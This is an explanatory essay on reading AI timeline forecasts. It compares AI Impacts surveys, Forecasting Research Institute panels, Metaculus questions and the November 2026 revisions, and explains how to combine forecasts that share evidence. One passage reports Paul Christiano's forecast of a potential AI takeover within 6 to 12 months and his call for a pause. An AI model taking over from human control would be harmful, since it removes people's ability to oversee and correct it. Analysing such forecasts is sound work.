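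## Reading expert surveys, panels and forecasting sites

In the autumn of 2026, researchers and forecasters published median dates for advanced AI that ranged from 2027 to 2098. A median date is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Almost all of these forecasts are about events narrower than the singularity, and much of the seventy-year gap comes from differences in those events and in how the questions describe them.

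### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its main question is when, if nothing disrupts scientific progress, the world will have high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey.

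The latest results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake.

The surveys also ask when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The median was 2098 in the latest survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports medians of 2116 for 2023 and 2164 for 2022.

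In 2016 AI Impacts also asked about a version of Good's argument in which feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, once AI systems do nearly all research and development. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. So most of them expected machines to speed up progress eventually, but doubted a sudden change. These answers are ten years old, so we can learn little from them about what researchers think now that AI systems do some of the research.

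### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity's survival, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had done well on shorter-range questions in earlier tournaments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, describes two questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

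The first question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The experts' figures were 3%, 46% and 85%. The second question was when a single system would pass four tests: a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, questions from many fields, programming problems like those in job interviews, and learning an old Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Few people answered these questions, and only nine of those who gave dates for the second were AI specialists.

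The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In this round, AGI meant an AI system on sale to customers that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

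In the same round, panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from the writer Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave level 10 a probability of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. A singularity before 2040 would surely count as level 10, so both groups seem to think the chance of one by then is about one in ten at most. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

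### Metaculus and two other forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who signs up, has two well-known questions about AGI. The easier one requires a "weakly general" system that passes a set of mostly academic tests. The harder one also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. According to Hadshar, the median forecasts in October 2022 were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the easier one, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, with about 1,900.

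The gap between the two dates has therefore shrunk from twelve years to four. The date for the easier question is the same as it was four years ago, which seems odd given how much AI has improved since. Some forecasters may doubt that anyone will run the exact tests the question names.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early dates mainly on METR's time horizon, and calls the effect of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model. If there are far too many AI researchers for the available computing power to test their ideas, he thinks progress could stall or "go vertical". He published this in June 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic.

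The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 when AI would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said such AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer is 2029 to 2031. Yet 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. About a quarter thought recursive self-improvement already existed, while 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. The sample is small, but the answers show that researchers disagree about what today's systems are doing as well as about the future.

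### The revisions of November 2026

After METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's pace had doubled, several forecasters changed their predicted dates. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance before 2029.

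The change was sudden. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that its dates were only slightly earlier than before. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog noted that Kokotajlo had lowered his probability that AI could automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, from 25% to 23%. By November, the group's members gave that event probabilities of between 35% and 65%.

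They got their new dates for the superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. Staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. A simple model by Tom Davidson predicted superintelligence in about a year, if software improvements alone can keep the loop going.

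The group also kept only the simulated histories from its existing model that matched METR's estimate, and their median arrival date was February 2027. I would give this result the least weight, because the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up at less than 4%, so the filter leaves only the model's most extreme histories. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. The date moved later when they required the histories to match a smaller speed-up in May.

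Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, went further. According to thezvi, he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The word "potential" leaves unclear how likely he thinks a takeover is. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" limits her claim to where a simple extrapolation leads. She also said that the debate most urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

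Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts moved in the right direction but some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and said that unless development slowed, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought people should have changed most of their estimate months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

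The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved toward an earlier date that month. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". He argued that companies were paying experts to teach models skills such as using Excel or a web browser, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn on the job as people do. He also found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve the problem of learning. METR's report covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't rebut this argument.

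Naam remained sceptical because of the workplace data from OpenAI and Google. The forecasts he criticizes imply that next year AI will be able to complete tasks that take people years. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. But he wrote in October 2024, in a post cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Taken literally, that could be earlier than the median expert's date on FRI's panel. So a person can be sceptical of an explosion in 2027 and still expect human-level AI before most surveyed researchers do.

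### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Date of answers | Sample | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No disruption to science | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Same survey | Machines can do every occupation | No disruption to science | 2098 |
| Hadshar | October 2022 | 32–34 superforecasters | One system passes four tests | None | 2060 |
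| Hadshar | October 2022 | 23–24 experts | Same | None | 2046 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Panel experts | Most panelists agree AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Panel superforecasters | Same | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,800 users | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
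| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 users | General AI, including a robot | None | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 2034 |
| Playtech | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI matches a well-trained person | None | 2029–2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
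| thezvi | November 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | No deliberate slowdown | Probably 2028 |

### Why the dates are decades apart

The events generally get harder as the dates get later. A superhuman AI researcher only has to do one kind of work. FRI's AGI has to beat professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price, and HLMI includes physical work as well. One person could expect the first in 2028, the second in 2033 and the third in 2045 without contradiction.

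None of these events requires anyone to use the AI. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. A forecast about employment could therefore give a date a decade later than his forecast of AGI, even if both forecasters agree about the technology.

A median date can also depend on a condition. FRI's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If one person held both median views, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. That overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median at about 2057.

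Dropping the AI Futures Project's condition that nobody slows down could change its conclusion from "likely" to "unlikely". For example, if a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%.

Wording can matter more than either. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. The AI Impacts survey's date for occupations should therefore be no later than its date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different respondents answer the two questions, so no individual has to notice the contradiction. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. "Every occupation" may make people think of judges or priests, while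 "every task" may make them think of a list of technical problems.

Accurate reports of the same survey can leave readers with opposite impressions, depending on how the answers were analysed. The 2023 survey is usually summarised as giving a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations and makes some other changes. In that version, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and a quarter of the experts give 1% or less by 2048.

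The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were also inconsistent. They gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, a larger group of them gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Some of them may have expected Bostrom to count a less capable system as AGI.

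FRI also asked panelists what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The first report confused readers by presenting this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. FRI corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Two panelists with very different expectations could both answer 23%. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", which leaves no chance that a majority will. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

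The samples also differ, and neither represents everyone with relevant knowledge. AI Impacts invites people who have published at any of six academic venues, but the leading companies publish there less than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented. The AI Futures Project consists of people who study fast AI progress full time, and someone who expected little to happen this century would be unlikely to join.

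Finally, some of the answers are old. The latest AI Impacts respondents made their forecasts more than a year before Claude Mythos appeared. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which reports an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, is more misleading. Its respondents answered in 2012 and 2013, but it looks like a recent survey because it went online in August 2025 as a copy of an older paper.

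### Whether forecasters have been too slow

The clearest recent surprise is in mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A foundation offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven famous problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that FRI's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with the top quarter giving at least 81% and the bottom quarter at most 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

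In November 2026, one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which is on the list. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If mathematicians accept the proof, the surveyed researchers' forecast was about 24 years too late.

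FRI's panel was also too cautious about METR's time horizon. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was nearly all the growth the panel had expected, with more than seven months of the year left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

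However, early results from long-range questions make forecasters look slower than they are. If an event forecast for 2040 happens in 2026, we know at once that the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2040. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions and correctly gives each event a 10% chance of happening within three years. After three years, about ten will have happened, and a critic who looks only at those will conclude that she is always too slow. A fair test would compare the number of events that have happened with the number she expected by then. The time-horizon question comes closer to this because it was about the end of 2026, but it is only one question.

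People with very short timelines have expected progress to be faster than it was. AI advanced more slowly in 2025 than the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted, and Musk's date for AI smarter than any human passed without such a system. Recent evidence suggests that the typical surveyed expert underestimated the pace. But most of that evidence concerns benchmarks and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, so experts may have been less wrong about messier work.

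A good record on short-term questions may not help much with these forecasts. Superforecasters built their record on questions that usually resolved within about a year, so they could learn from their mistakes, and they could start from how often similar events had happened before. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI, and the nearest precedents are disputed. In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but by 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. The questions were different, but such a large reversal suggests that their general skill had not given them a stable view of the subject.

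AI systems that make forecasts have a similar problem. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best ones now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When FRI tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The AI Futures Project's forecast answers a conditional question.

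### Combining forecasts that share evidence

Christiano, Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Mowshowitz all expressed alarm in November, but they share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report their biggest single source. Their separate methods also overlap, since most use measurements from Anthropic over roughly the same period.

Counting shared evidence several times can make us far too confident. Suppose we start with a 10% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, or odds of 1 to 9. If METR's report triples the odds, they become 3 to 9, or 25%. If we instead count the report once for each of the five people, we triple the odds five times, multiplying them by 243, and the chance rises to 96%.

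We shouldn't ignore four of the five, because each may notice something different in the report. Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of overlapping opinions is worth. If n forecasters are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Even in a large survey of 1,580 researchers, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the equivalent number to about 10. Researchers read the same papers and see the same products, so a larger sample does little to correct the errors they share. These correlations are guesses, but even a rough guess is better than assuming they are zero.

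A reader can do most of this without the formula by listing the main evidence behind each forecast, grouping forecasts that rely on the same evidence, and counting each group once. The November revisions would form one group, and the AI Impacts survey another. Alexander's June forecast predates METR's report, but he helped write *AI 2027* and relies partly on the AI Futures Project's models, so his forecast belongs close to the first group.

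We have to convert forecasts into probabilities of the same event by the same date before averaging them. Averaging the median dates instead can hide a substantial chance that the event happens soon. If we give equal weight to one view with a median of 2027 and another with a median of 2050, the average is about 2038, which seems to leave plenty of time. But if the first view gives the event a 60% chance by the end of 2027 and the second gives it 3%, the combined chance by then is 31.5%.

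FRI's spring panel and Metaculus's July medians don't reflect METR's report, so we can start from them and adjust once for it. Forecasts that the same people make after reading the report will already reflect it, so adjusting those forecasts would count it twice.
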